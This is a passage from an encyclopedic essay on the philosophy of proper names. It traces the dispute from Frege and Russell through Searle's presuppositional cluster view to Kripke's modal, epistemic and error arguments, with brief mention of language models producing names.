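# Can intentional content fix reference? Searle's reply to Kripke, and its bearing on AI

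## Names and descriptions before 1970

Reference is the relation between a symbol or a thought and the thing it stands for. The name "Vienna" refers to a city, for example, and "Aristotle" to a philosopher. Philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about what makes a name refer to its bearer, the thing it names. John Searle, an American philosopher of language and mind, held that the content of speakers' mental states determines what a name refers to. Saul Kripke argued in lectures given in 1970 that speakers can refer without any content that singles out the bearer, and most philosophers of language took his side. The dispute also bears on artificial intelligence, because language models constantly produce names, and it is far from obvious what, if anything, connects those names to their bearers.

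The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete, which means roughly that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind settles every arithmetical question. Many people who use his name know only this about him. Yet when one of them says "Gödel must have been clever", the remark is about Gödel, and its truth depends on whether he was clever. One explanation is that Gödel fits the single fact the speaker has in mind. Another is that the speaker picked up the name from other people, who had it from others, in a series that leads back to those who knew him.

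Deciding between these explanations is part of metasemantics, the study of what gives a symbol or state its meaning or reference. A semanticist describing English can take it as given that "Gödel" refers to Gödel and use that to work out which sentences are true. A metasemantic theory is meant to explain why "Gödel" refers to Gödel.

The speaker's belief about Gödel is an intentional state, a mental state that is about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing this technical term with the everyday "intention", because intending to do something is just one intentional state among many, alongside believing, desiring and perceiving. The intentional content of a state is what it represents, and under which aspect. Someone may think of the same man as a logician or as a neighbour, and the content need not be expressible in words. *Intentionality*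 also raises the puzzle of how a state inside one person can essentially involve another person who is far away. For example, Ava believes that Lionel Jospin, a former French prime minister, is a Socialist. She may never have seen Jospin, yet it seems essential to her belief that it is about him in particular.

A definite description is a phrase of the form "the so-and-so" that is meant to pick out exactly one thing, such as "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic". According to the description theory of names, a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions its users associate with it.

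That formula covers two different claims. Suppose an archivist calls the person who wrote an unsigned letter "Martha". She might treat "Martha" as a synonym for "the person who wrote this letter". The description then gives the name's meaning, and "Martha wrote this letter" means only that the person who wrote this letter wrote it. Or she might use the description once, to pick out the person she is naming, and afterwards use the name simply for that person. The description then fixes the name's reference without being part of its meaning. Kripke made this distinction standard in 1970. Earlier writers did not draw it so sharply, and much of the argument over Searle's early work is about which claim he meant.

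### Frege and Russell

The German logician Gottlob Frege opened the modern discussion in 1892 with a puzzle about identity. The Roman orator Marcus Tullius Cicero was long known in English as Tully. If a name contributes only its bearer to a sentence, then "Tully is Cicero" and "Tully is Tully" both mean that a certain man is himself. But a schoolchild can learn something only from the first sentence.

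The same trouble arises for beliefs. If Jacques Chirac kicked Jospin, and Jospin was the prime minister, then Chirac kicked the prime minister, whatever anyone calls him. But swapping one name for another name of the same thing can change whether a report of someone's belief is true. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus, but in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ava sees the planet shining, knows it as Hesperus, and thinks Phosphorus is a different planet. She believes that Hesperus is shining and does not believe that Phosphorus is, without being irrational.

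Frege's answer was that a name has two semantic properties, a reference and a sense. The reference is the object the name stands for, and the sense is the way the name presents that object. "Tully" and "Cicero" share a reference but differ in sense, so the thought that Tully is Cicero differs from the thought that Tully is Tully. Zvolenszky (2012), in *Searle on Analyticity, Necessity, and Proper Names*, lists three roles usually assigned to sense: it is what a name contributes to the meaning of a longer expression, it determines which object the name refers to, and it is what a competent speaker grasps. Frege illustrated senses with descriptions, though he never said that every sense must be a description. In a footnote he observed that one person may take "Aristotle" in the sense of "the pupil of Plato and teacher of Alexander the Great" while another takes it in the sense of "the teacher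 of Alexander the Great who was born in Stagira". He tolerated such variation in everyday speech as long as the reference stayed the same, but wanted to keep it out of a perfect language.

Bertrand Russell came to descriptions with a further problem in view, that of true denials of existence. "Pegasus does not exist" is true. If the name's whole job were to bring Pegasus into the sentence, there would be nothing for it to bring in, and the sentence ought to be meaningless. Russell's theory of descriptions, which he published in 1905, removes the appearance that such a sentence mentions an object at all. He analysed "The F is G" as the claim that exactly one thing is F and that this thing is G:

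∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

The denial "The F does not exist" then becomes the claim that it is not the case that exactly one thing is F:

¬∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x))

Neither formula contains a term that stands for the F. If "Pegasus" abbreviates "the winged horse that Bellerophon rode", then "Pegasus does not exist" means that there is no such horse, which is both meaningful and true. The same analysis explains how identity statements can be informative. "Tully is Cicero" means that the one and only F is the one and only G, and a person can know who the F is and who the G is without knowing that they are the same man.

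So Russell took ordinary names to be disguised descriptions. He wrote, in a passage quoted in McKinsey's *Kripke's Objections to Description Theories of Names* (1978), that even proper names "are usually really descriptions", and that the description needed to express the thought varies between people and, for one person, over time. McKinsey finds two theses in this passage. The weaker is that whenever someone uses a name for a thing not currently in front of them, the thought they express can be stated by replacing the name with a description. The stronger is that the name has the same meaning as that description. He calls theories that include the stronger thesis "short-for-descriptions" theories, and those that accept only the weaker one "fixed-by-attributes" theories. A philosopher can therefore hold that descriptions play a large part in thinking about Aristotle and still deny that "Aristotle"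 has a definition.

Zvolenszky sets out the usual textbook objections to a theory that ties each name to a single description. A philosopher associates "Aristotle" both with writing the *Metaphysics* and with being Plato's most famous student, and nothing in her use of the name shows which description determines whom she means if the two fit different men. A historian who thinks first of Alexander's teacher would mean something different by the name, so "Aristotle" would be ambiguous without anyone noticing. And if "Aristotle" meant "the teacher of Alexander the Great", it would be a necessary truth that Aristotle taught someone, but he might have chosen another career.

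### Searle's "Proper Names"

Searle took up the subject in his Oxford dissertation, which Ayupov (2025) identifies as the source of his short article "Proper Names", published in the journal *Mind* in 1958. Searle begins the article by asking whether proper names have senses and ends by answering "yes, in a loose sort of way".

The affirmative part of the answer rests on how people learn and teach names. According to Kawczyński (2009), in *Założeniowa teoria nazw własnych Searle'a* ("Searle's presuppositional theory of proper names"), Searle held that a name's bearer can be identified for a learner only by pointing to it or describing it. Either way, the learner must notice some of the object's characteristics. On his view, a name without any sense could not become correlated with one particular object, so the rules for using a name must be logically connected in some way with the object's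 characteristics.

To find the characteristics that belong to "Aristotle", Searle proposed asking the people who use the name which facts about him they regard as essential and established. They might say that he taught Alexander, studied under Plato, wrote the *Metaphysics* and came from Stagira. Someone who uses the name to say something about Aristotle, in what Searle called a referring use, does not state any of these descriptions but presupposes that there is one object of which "a sufficient but so far unspecified number" of them are true. The connection between the name and the descriptions is loose because no single description is indispensable and the language has no rule for how many are enough.

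Searle thought this vagueness was what made names useful. To explain why languages have names as well as descriptions, he considered what would happen if people replaced "Aristotle" with "the teacher of Alexander". It would then be a necessary truth, he argued, that the man they spoke of taught Alexander, although it is a contingent fact that Aristotle ever taught. Searle thus used the objection from necessity, twelve years before Kripke's lectures, against the idea that a single description could replace a name. Speakers who relied on descriptions would also have to agree each time on exactly what makes the object the one it is. Names, which Searle called "pegs on which to hang descriptions", let them refer to the object without that agreement.

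He did keep one necessity. It is a necessary fact, he suggested, that Aristotle has the "logical sum, inclusive disjunction" of the properties commonly attributed to him. If those properties are F₁ to Fₙ, the claim is

F₁(Aristotle) ∨ F₂(Aristotle) ∨ … ∨ Fₙ(Aristotle)

and anyone with none of them could not be Aristotle. The disjunction is weaker than the presupposition, since one true member is enough to make it true, while a "sufficient number" might be three or ten. Searle did not say how the two requirements fit together.

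Searle identified two kinds of sentence in which a speaker does more than presuppose the descriptions associated with a name. The first is the identity statement. Someone who says "This is Aristotle" asserts that enough of the descriptions are true of the man in question. "Tully is Cicero" may be analytic, or true by the rules of language alone, for people who connect the same presuppositions with both names, and Searle thought that most people who say it do. Someone else might use the same words to report a historical discovery. He compared "Shakespeare is Bacon", whose defenders plainly do not take themselves to be reporting on English usage. The second is the existence statement. Someone who says "Aristotle never existed" asserts that enough of the usual presuppositions are false. Searle thus used the descriptions to answer both Frege's puzzle and Russell's.

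Eleven years later, in his book *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle returned to names and to what a speaker must have in mind to use one. McKinsey condenses the requirement that he and like-minded philosophers imposed. When a speaker uses a name for something that he is not perceiving at the time, the name refers to an object only if

- the object is the one and only thing with some property F,
- the speaker believes that exactly one thing is F, and
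- F does not beg the question.

The last condition rules out replies such as "the one I have in mind" when somebody asks whom the speaker means. The person who knows one fact about Gödel can meet it by answering "the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic." He has only that one description, though, so it matters a great deal whose descriptions count. Searle's instruction to ask "the users" of a name suggests that the whole community's descriptions count, and logicians and biographers can supply many for "Gödel" without the speaker's help. His remark that an identity may be analytic for one person and synthetic for another suggests that each speaker has his own set of descriptions. Searle does not choose between these two ideas in the 1958 article.

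### Strawson on presupposition, Wittgenstein on Moses

Searle borrowed the notion of presupposition from the Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson, who had used it in 1950 against Russell. On Russell's analysis, "The king of France is wise" is false, because part of its meaning is that France has exactly one king. Strawson thought that the remark, made today, is neither true nor false, because it can be either only if France has a king. In this sense, a sentence p presupposes a sentence q when q must be true for p to be either true or false. Ordinary implication is different, because q may be false when p is false. "Fido is a brown dog" implies that Fido is a dog, but if the sentence is false, Fido may not be a dog. On Strawson's view, "The king of France is wise" can be false only if France has a king.

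In his book *Individuals* (1959), Strawson applied the idea to names. He held that speaker and hearer must each be able to identify the object a name refers to, but may do so in different ways. If one knows Aristotle as Plato's student and the other knows him as Alexander's teacher, they still understand each other. Strawson also described a composite description drawn from the facts people mention most often about the bearer. Zvolenszky therefore credits him with two proposals, a set of descriptions for the community and a separate requirement on individual users, and notes that an objection to one need not apply to the other.

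Philosophers regularly cite a passage on Moses in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) as an ancestor of Searle's view. Wittgenstein observed that "Moses did not exist" may mean, among other things, that the Israelites had no single leader when they left Egypt, or that their leader was not called Moses. The sense of the sentence depends on which description the speaker takes as the definition. Searle agreed that when someone says Aristotle never existed, it is unsettled exactly which statements they are denying. Wittgenstein went further and held that the sense of every other proposition about Moses also depends on which description is taken as the definition.

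Zvolenszky thinks that he went too far, and that Searle was right to stop where he did. Nobody who hears "Moses had a beard" needs to ask which description of Moses the speaker had in mind, but hearers do need to ask this about statements of existence. She supports the contrast with an example from Gareth Evans, a philosopher who wrote on reference in the 1970s. If a stranger announced that Ronald Reagan does not exist, Evans would not know whether the stranger meant that there was no fortieth president or that someone else held the office. The question does not arise when a name has only one description attached to it. If a traveller books a flight under the invented name "Agatha Hermer" and rings the next day to say that Agatha Hermer does not exist, the receptionist understands at once that the booking was for nobody. This is the pattern to expect if speakers merely presuppose the descriptions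 in ordinary statements but assert them in existence statements. A theory that treats both kinds of statement alike has to explain the pattern in some other way.

### Was it a theory of definitions?

Textbooks commonly present Searle as a "cluster theorist" who replaced Frege's single definition with a bundle of descriptions. Kawczyński points out that David Cooper did propose this. In 1972 Cooper proposed defining "Aristotle" as "something that has a sufficient number of the following properties", followed by the list. A speaker who accepted this definition could replace the name with the long phrase wherever it occurred. Searle never offered such a replacement. In Kawczyński's view, Cooper treated the name and the descriptions as having the same meaning, while Searle thought the relation between them was partly pragmatic, a matter of what speakers take for granted when they use the name.

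Zvolenszky's case against the textbook story has two parts. The first concerns the word "necessary" in Searle's remark about the disjunction. Since 1970 philosophers have tended to read the remark as a claim about every way the world might have gone. Read that way, it is clearly false, since Aristotle could have died in infancy, before doing anything he is famous for. Zvolenszky argues that Searle meant that the disjunction follows from the rules for using the name, which is how most philosophers of the 1950s used both "necessary" and "analytic". Her best evidence is that Searle reprinted the passage almost word for word in *Speech Acts* but changed "necessary truth" to "analytic truth". Elsewhere in the 1958 article, Searle calls it contingent that people use their words as they do. Zvolenszky replies that every truth expressed in words would be contingent in that sense, so it can't be the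 sense in which he called the disjunction necessary.

The change of wording is good evidence that Searle saw no difference between the two notions, and it greatly weakens the complaint that he overlooked Aristotle's other possible careers. But his claim that the disjunction is analytic is itself open to challenge, because it implies that anyone who understands "Aristotle" can know without research that Aristotle did at least one of the things people say he did. Zvolenszky raises this difficulty herself, using Kripke's example of Jonah. Some historians hold that Jonah was a real prophet and that the biblical story about him is entirely legend. They may be mistaken, but they do not seem to be contradicting themselves.

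The second part of her case is meant to deal with this. She asks what must hold for "Aristotle was wise" to be true. One possibility is that the descriptions are part of the sentence's truth conditions, the circumstances in which it is true. The other is that the descriptions only help to determine who Aristotle is, and the sentence's truth then depends only on whether that man was wise. This second option would be absurd for definite descriptions. When Zvolenszky was writing, "The Queen of England is wise" and "The successor of King George VI is wise" concerned the same woman, yet they clearly describe the world differently. The option is attractive for names, and many philosophers since John Stuart Mill have thought that "Cicero was an orator" and "Tully was an orator" are true in the same circumstances.

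She concedes that Searle's article is compatible with both options, but recommends the second because it suits his purposes better and answers the standard objections. On that reading, nobody has to choose the official descriptions, since none of them is part of what the speaker says. The historian and the philosopher mean the same by "Aristotle was wise" because the same man figures in the truth conditions of both their statements. "Aristotle did at least one of the famous deeds" is no longer analytic, because it attributes deeds to a man rather than repeating a definition.

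This last claim does not go far enough. Suppose, with Strawson, that a sentence containing "Aristotle" is true or false only if some one person satisfies a sufficient number of the descriptions, and that the name refers to this person. Now consider the sentence "Aristotle satisfies at least one of the descriptions". If it has a truth value, the presupposition is met, so its subject satisfies a sufficient number of them, and therefore at least one, and the sentence is true. It can lack a truth value, but nobody could use it to say something false, and a competent speaker could work this out without empirical investigation. The historians who think that Jonah did none of the deeds in the Bible would still be saying something that cannot be true. Moving the descriptions out of the truth conditions therefore removes the definition but does not solve the difficulty about Jonah. It also fits Searle's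 text poorly, because he wrote explicitly that the disjunction is a necessary fact. If he meant "analytic" by "necessary", as Zvolenszky argues in the first part of her case, then he asserted what she denies on his behalf in the second.

She has the stronger argument on the narrower question of definitions. The account she draws from the 1958 article gives no synonym for "Aristotle" in ordinary statements. She also doubts that Kripke's choice between giving a name's meaning and fixing its reference suits Searle very well, since the presuppositions speakers share do more than pick out the name's bearer but don't define the name. She adds that Kripke was more careful here than those who retold his lectures, because he described Searle's article first of all as an account of how a name's reference is determined.

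### McKinsey's objection from identity statements

Michael McKinsey gave the most direct argument that Searle had brought definitions back. In *Searle on Proper Names* (1971), which appeared a year after Kripke's lectures but does not depend on them, he argued that neither of two possible readings of Searle's theory solves Frege's puzzle, and that the more plausible one commits Searle to the view that names are short for descriptions. Kawczyński follows the reasoning step by step.

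McKinsey ascribes to Searle three theses that are hard to hold together. The first is that no name has the same sense as a definite description. The second is that every referring use of a name presupposes that the bearer has at least one of a set of identifying properties. The third is that an identity statement between two names is analytic if the names carry the same presuppositions and synthetic if they do not.

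Let F and G be the identifying properties, and write (ιx)Fx for "the one and only thing that is F". On the first reading, a use of "Cicero" presupposes

"Cicero" denotes (ιx)Fx, or "Cicero" denotes (ιx)Gx

and a use of "Tully" presupposes the same with "Tully" in place of "Cicero". Suppose that the F and the G are different men, that "Cicero" denotes the F and that "Tully" denotes the G. Both presuppositions are true and they match, so "Tully is Cicero" should be analytic. Yet it is false. The first reading therefore cannot be what Searle intended.

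The second reading moves the "or" inside the description, so that a use of "Cicero" presupposes

"Cicero" denotes (ιx)(Fx ∨ Gx)

Here, matching presuppositions do guarantee a single bearer. McKinsey then allows for differences between speakers. One associates F and G with both names, and for her "Tully is Cicero" is analytic. Another associates F and G with "Cicero" but F and H with "Tully", and for him it is synthetic. To find out what the statement presupposes for the second speaker, McKinsey tries the following: if "Cicero is Tully" is true or false for him, then

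(ιx)(Fx ∨ Gx) = (ιx)(Fx ∨ Hx)

This fails because when Cicero and Tully are two different men, the statement is false, so it does have a truth value, and the equation is false too. McKinsey concluded that presupposition cannot account for the content of an identity statement. If the descriptions are still to explain why "Tully is Cicero" is informative, they apparently have to be part of what the speaker says, which returns Searle to Frege's view.

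Kawczyński replies that McKinsey tested the wrong presupposition. No statement should presuppose its own truth, and the equation simply restates in descriptive form what "Cicero is Tully" asserts. What the second speaker takes for granted is something about the two names:

"Cicero" denotes (ιx)(Fx ∨ Gx), and "Tully" denotes (ιx)(Fx ∨ Hx)

That can be true whether the identity is true or false, as a presupposition should be.

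The repair is sound, and it suggests an answer to Frege's puzzle in which descriptions are not part of what is asserted and neither name has to abbreviate one. A hearer who shares those two presuppositions and accepts "Cicero is Tully" can infer that the thing that is F or G is also the thing that is F or H, which the hearer may not have known before. This information comes from the assertion together with the presuppositions. "Cicero is Cicero" would give the hearer no such information.

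McKinsey's charge does not quite match what Searle wrote, but it comes close to his own words on identity statements, which he counted among the exceptions in which speakers assert the descriptions. Zvolenszky concedes this. She can welcome the resulting instability in "Moses did not exist", since people do wonder what a speaker means by it. They do not wonder in the same way about "Tully is Cicero", and she leaves a better treatment of identity statements still to be worked out. So McKinsey's argument succeeds against Searle's handling of one small class of sentences, but it gives no reason to think that "Aristotle" abbreviates a description in "Aristotle was wise".

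Kawczyński also maintains that what the speaker presupposes about the names must be true, because nobody can be mistaken about what he believes. This confuses having a belief with the belief being true. The person who knows one fact about Gödel can hardly be wrong that he believes "Gödel" denotes the man who proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but he may be wrong that it does.

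## Kripke's case against descriptions, 1970

*Naming and Necessity*, the lightly edited transcript of three lectures Kripke gave at Princeton in January 1970, argues that descriptions do not give the meaning of ordinary names and in most cases do not fix their reference either. Kripke gave up the idea that a name is synonymous with a description in 1963 and 1964, but for a while he still thought a description might determine what the name refers to. The order matters for Searle because a theory that does not treat the content connected with a name as its definition can survive without synonymy, but not if that content also fails to fix the reference.

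### Six theses and a condition

Kripke cites Searle's 1958 article as a standard source for what he calls the cluster concept theory of names. He thought that he was stating the theory more precisely than its supporters had, and he did so in six theses about a speaker A and a name "X". Slightly simplified, they are:

1. To every name "X" there corresponds a cluster of properties, namely those that A believes X to have.
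2. A believes that one of these properties, or several of them together, single out exactly one thing.
3. If exactly one object has most of the properties, or a weighted most, then "X" refers to that object.
4. If no single object does, "X" refers to nothing.
5. A knows a priori that if X exists, X has most of the properties.
6. It is a necessary truth that if X exists, X has most of the properties.

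Thesis 1 only defines the cluster. Theses 3 and 4 describe a kind of vote among the properties in it. Kripke compares this to a vote among shareholders, since some properties may carry more weight than others and some may carry none.

Theses 5 and 6 use the notions of a priori knowledge and necessity, which most philosophers of the time conflated. Knowledge is a priori if it does not rest on experience, while a truth is necessary if things could not have been otherwise. Since one notion is about knowledge and the other is about how the world might have been, it takes an argument to show that they coincide. Kripke's example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the conjecture is true, it is presumably necessarily true, yet when he spoke nobody knew a priori whether it was true. The distinction matters here because a philosopher who thinks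 that descriptions only fix reference can drop thesis 6 but, in Kripke's view, still has to accept thesis 5.

Kripke adds that, in any successful theory, the properties that count in the vote must not involve the notion of reference in a way that cannot be eliminated. *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011), a set of lecture notes, explains the point with the description "the person called 'Aristotle'". To find out who fits that description, one must already know who "Aristotle" refers to.

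Kripke's target was the English logician William Kneale, who had proposed that "Socrates" means "the individual called 'Socrates'". Kneale argued that this definition explains why it is trifling to learn that Socrates was called Socrates, but informative to learn that the most famous Greek philosopher was. Kripke replies that it is equally trifling to learn that horses are called "horses", yet nobody concludes that "horse" means "thing called a 'horse'". Someone who has no idea what quarks are can still tell that "Quarks are called 'quarks'" must be true if the word means anything, just by understanding "is called".

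Kneale's past tense raises a further difficulty. A speaker could decide to use "Socrates" for whomever the Greeks called by that name, and this would not be circular. But then it would not be trifling to say that Socrates was called "Socrates", because the Greeks might have called him something else. The prophet Isaiah, for example, would not have recognised the English name "Isaiah". The remark becomes trifling only if it means that Socrates is the man whom the speaker calls "Socrates", and then the description cannot fix the name's reference, just as a person who resolves to use "Glunk" for the man he calls "Glunk" has not yet named anybody.

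### Possible worlds and rigid designators

Testing thesis 6 requires considering what might have been true of Aristotle. Philosophers usually do this by speaking of possible worlds, an idea Kripke explains with two dice, A and B. The dice can land in thirty-six ways but actually land in only one. Schoolchildren calculating the chance of throwing an eleven count all thirty-six outcomes without supposing that thirty-five other pairs of dice exist somewhere. Similarly, a possible world is a way the whole world might have been.

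Kripke says that possible worlds are "stipulated, not discovered by powerful telescopes". Someone who says "Suppose Nixon had lost the 1968 election" has already said that the supposition is about Nixon, and doesn't need to search another world for a man who resembles him. Similarly, if we describe an outcome of rolling two dice as A showing six and B showing five, we don't need to work out which die is A, because we specified the outcome in those terms.

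A rigid designator is an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible world in which that thing exists. "The President of the United States in 1970" is not rigid. It picks out Nixon, but if Hubert Humphrey had won the election, it would have picked out Humphrey. "Nixon" is rigid, because although someone other than Nixon might have been President, nobody other than Nixon might have been Nixon. Rigidity concerns what the name stands for when we use it in our language to talk about other possibilities, not what people in those possibilities would call him. Some descriptions are rigid too, such as "the smallest prime", which picks out the number two in every possible world.

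The difference shows up even in a simple sentence such as "Aristotle was fond of dogs". Let D(x, w) mean that x is fond of dogs in the possible world w, and let a be the man Aristotle. If the name is rigid, the sentence correctly describes w if and only if

D(a, w)

Suppose instead that the name abbreviates "the last great philosopher of antiquity", and let L(x, w) mean that x is a last great philosopher of antiquity in w. On Russell's analysis of descriptions, the sentence correctly describes w if and only if

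∃x (L(x, w) ∧ ∀y (L(y, w) → y = x) ∧ D(x, w))

If Aristotle was the last great philosopher of antiquity, the two conditions give the same result in the actual world. They can give different results in a world where someone else was, because the second condition then depends on whether that person liked dogs, although the sentence is about Aristotle.

### The modal argument

Speaks (2005), in *Kripke's attack on descriptivism*, sets out the argument from these considerations in general terms. Applied to Aristotle, it runs:

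1. "Aristotle" is a rigid designator.
2. "The teacher of Alexander" is not a rigid designator, since someone else might have taught Alexander.
3. If one expression is rigid and another is not, they do not have the same meaning.
4. Therefore, "Aristotle" does not mean "the teacher of Alexander".

Premise 3 holds because replacing an expression with a synonym should never turn a truth into a falsehood. The sentence "Aristotle might have existed without being the teacher of Alexander" is true, but it becomes false if "Aristotle" replaces "the teacher of Alexander".

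Searle had raised a similar objection to single descriptions in 1958 and concluded that a name is associated with a set of them. Kripke answers that a larger set does not help, because Aristotle might have done none of the things for which people remember him. Kripke admits to a feeling that being evil is somehow part of the meaning of "Hitler", but he thinks the feeling is an illusion, because Hitler might have lived quietly in Linz all his life and still have been Hitler.

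Kripke allows that people who called the disjunction of Aristotle's properties necessary may have meant something else by "necessary". On Zvolenszky's reading of Searle, the modal argument does not apply to Searle's view. Other philosophers have tried to answer the argument by changing how a description applies to other possible worlds, either by giving it wide scope or by tying it to the actual world.

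Another, simpler response is to give up the claim about meaning and say that the descriptions only determine whom "Aristotle" refers to. The modal argument does not apply to this view, but Kripke points out that it loses some of the description theory's appeal. If "Moses" is synonymous with "the man who led the Israelites out of Egypt", then "Moses did not exist" means that no one man did that. If the description only fixes the reference, the two statements are not equivalent. Moses might have preferred a comfortable life at the Egyptian court. Perhaps nobody would then have led the Israelites out, but Moses would still have existed. Anyone who adopts this view therefore needs a new account of statements about existence and identity.

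### Fixing a reference: the metre and Neptune

Kripke agreed that descriptions sometimes fix reference, and his main example is the metre. In it, someone defines one metre as the length of a stick S at a time t₀ and has no other standard for the metre. Wittgenstein had claimed that one can say neither that the standard metre in Paris is one metre long nor that it is not. Kripke found this baffling, since the stick is presumably about 39.37 inches long, and nothing seems to prevent it from having a length in metres too.

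The definition uses the stick to pick out a length, and "one metre" then stands for that length in every possible world, so "one metre" is not synonymous with "the length of S at t₀". If somebody had heated the stick before t₀, it would have been longer than one metre at t₀. It is therefore a contingent truth that S was one metre long at t₀. Yet the person who introduced the unit did not have to measure the stick to know this. Kripke concludes that people can know some contingent truths a priori.

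That conclusion surprised philosophers who thought that anything known without investigation had to be necessary. Kripke himself wondered how much the person with the stick knows. It seems plausible, he writes in a footnote, that merely setting up a system of measurement does not teach anyone a new fact about the world. He thought a more careful statement of the link between the a priori and the necessary might survive the example, but he did not know how to formulate one.

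Kripke's example of "Neptune" is closer to ordinary names. Astronomers inferred the planet's existence from irregularities in the orbits of other planets. If the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier named it before anyone had seen it, Kripke says, he fixed the reference of "Neptune" as the planet that caused those irregularities. Le Verrier could then know a priori that if a planet caused them, Neptune did. He could also believe that Neptune would not have caused them if something had knocked it off course a million years earlier. Kripke treats "Jack the Ripper" similarly, as a name the London police introduced for whoever committed certain murders.

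In these cases a description fixes the reference of a name without giving its meaning. The question is whether the names of people such as Aristotle and Gödel work the same way.

### The epistemic argument

If they did, it should be possible to know something about Aristotle without doing any history, just as it is possible to know the length of stick S without measuring it. The epistemic argument starts from this consequence:

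1. If "Aristotle" meant "the person who did most of the deeds credited to Aristotle", with the deeds listed one by one, then a speaker who understood the name could know a priori that Aristotle, if he existed, did most of those deeds.
2. No speaker can know this a priori, because it takes historical evidence to show who did them.
3. Therefore, "Aristotle" does not have that meaning.

Speaks defends the first premise by substitution. Anyone can know a priori that the greatest philosopher of antiquity, if there was one, was the greatest philosopher of antiquity. If "Aristotle" were a synonym for the description, one could replace the description's second occurrence with the name, and the result would still be knowable a priori. But no one can know a priori that the greatest philosopher of antiquity, if there was one, was Aristotle.

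Stated like this, the argument is about meaning, and Speaks leaves open whether it also works against descriptions that only fix reference. *Naming & Necessity, Lecture Two*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, applies it to those descriptions too, which is closer to Kripke's text. Kripke holds that someone who fixes a name's reference by a description knows a priori that the thing named, if it exists, fits the description, as his examples of the metre and Neptune illustrate. But even when the usual beliefs about Gödel are correct, he says, a typical speaker hardly knows a priori that they are. So the epistemic argument, unlike the modal one, counts against some theories on which a description fixes a name's reference without giving its meaning. It also counts against Searle's disjunction, if that is read as an analytic truth.

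The epistemic argument doesn't rule out all such theories, however. Le Verrier knew which description he was using because he chose it. Kripke says that thesis 5 amounts to the claim that a sufficiently reflective speaker grasps the description theory and sees what follows from it. A defender could reply that something in a speaker's mind fixes the reference of "Aristotle" although the speaker cannot tell, even on reflection, exactly what it is. Content that need not be expressible in words might fix reference in this way. The speaker would then lack the a priori knowledge in question, and the epistemic argument would not apply.

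### The argument from ignorance and error

Kripke's remaining argument does not depend on what speakers can know about their own use of a name. It compares the descriptions they have with the person they are talking about:

1. If a speaker's descriptions fix the reference of a name, then the name refers to the one thing that fits most or enough of them, and to nothing if no single thing does.
2. Speakers often use a name for someone when their descriptions fit many people, somebody else, or nobody.
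3. Therefore, the speaker's descriptions do not in general fix the reference of a name.

The first kind of case is ignorance. Most people who have heard of Cicero can say only that he was a famous Roman orator, and they do not suppose that Rome had only one. Someone who has heard of Richard Feynman may say that he is "a physicist or something", and could say no more about Murray Gell-Mann, another leading physicist of the time. Kripke thinks this person still uses "Feynman" as a name for Feynman. If so, thesis 2 is false, because the speaker does not even believe he has a description that singles out one man.

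Other speakers know a description that fits exactly one person, but they cannot use it to identify him without relying on his name. For example, they know Einstein as the man who discovered the theory of relativity, but when asked what that theory is, they can only answer that it is Einstein's. They could look up the missing details in an encyclopedia, but Kripke doubts that their use of the name depends on encyclopedias existing.

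Errors are more damaging to the description theory, because the speaker's description may fit the wrong person. Kripke reports that many people thought Einstein's greatest achievement was inventing the atomic bomb. On the description theory, they would be using "Einstein" to refer to whoever invented it, or to nobody if no single person invented it. It seems clear that they were talking about Einstein and were wrong about him.

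In his best-known example, Kripke supposes that a man named Schmidt proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and that his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was credited with the proof. An ordinary speaker might be able to state the theorem correctly but believe nothing about Gödel except that Gödel proved it. Only Schmidt fits this description, so thesis 3 implies that the speaker has been referring to Schmidt. "But it seems to me that we are not," Kripke says. On his view, the speaker is referring to Gödel and has a false belief about him.

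The example rests on a judgement about an invented story. *What Kripke Should have Said* (Stanley 2008) discusses later work in which Machery, Mallon, Nichols and Stich argue that speakers in Hong Kong judge the story differently. Kripke also used examples from real life. Many of his listeners knew the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms for the natural numbers that bear his name. Kripke had heard that Richard Dedekind discovered them first, and that Peano credited Dedekind in footnotes that people ignored. If the description theory were correct, "Peano discovered the axioms" would be a trivial truth about Dedekind. But people who learn the history withdraw the statement, rather than saying that they had been right about Dedekind and had called him "Peano".

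Some philosophers accepted these verdicts but thought that a name could still sometimes behave like a description. When a lecturer says "Gödel relied on a diagonal argument in this step", perhaps she means whoever wrote the proof. Kripke compares this with two people who see Smith raking leaves in the distance and mistake him for Jones. When they say that Jones is raking the leaves, they in some sense refer to Smith, but "Jones" is still only a name for Jones. Likewise, the lecturer may be interested in whoever wrote the proof without "Gödel" becoming a name for that person. Kripke distinguishes the person a speaker has in mind on an occasion from the person the name stands for in the language, and his arguments concern the latter.

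A description can also fit nobody, as with Jonah. The biblical scholars whom Kripke cites regard even his journey to Nineveh as legend, but they think he existed, and an independent reference in the Second Book of Kings supports this view. All that remains of the usual description is "a Hebrew prophet", which fits many people. Adding that he was called "Jonah" does not help, since Hebrew has no "J" sound and his contemporaries must have called him something else. The name can still refer to him. The same is true of "Gödel" in a more far-fetched version of the Gödel story, in which atoms scatter at random and leave a supposed proof on a sheet of paper, the proof contains an error that nobody notices, and arithmetic is complete after all. In that case nobody proved arithmetic incomplete, but "Gödel" still refers to Gödel.

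The Feynman case shows that a speaker can refer to someone without having a description that only that person fits. The Gödel case shows that fitting the description is not enough to make someone the referent, and the Jonah case shows that it is not required. These objections to the description theory hold whether or not the description is meant to define the name, so they threaten Searle's view much more directly than the modal argument does.

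Donnellan (1970) also attacked the prevailing theory, in *Proper names and identifying descriptions*. He thought Kripke's position was very similar to his own, and that one of his counterexamples might have come from Kripke at second hand. One of his cases concerns Thales, whom most people know only as the Greek philosopher who held that everything is water. Suppose the ancient reports go back to a well-digger who held no such view, while an unknown hermit did hold it. People who use the name "Thales" would not be talking about the hermit. In another case, a child wakes during a party, meets a guest named Tom, and later tells his parents that Tom is a nice man. He can say this about Tom even if he remembers nothing that would distinguish Tom from other people.

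### Descriptions that rely on other people

A natural response is that the speakers in these examples know more than they first say. For instance, they know that people credit Gödel with the theorem. So perhaps "Gödel" refers to the man most people believe proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, who is still Gödel in the Schmidt story.

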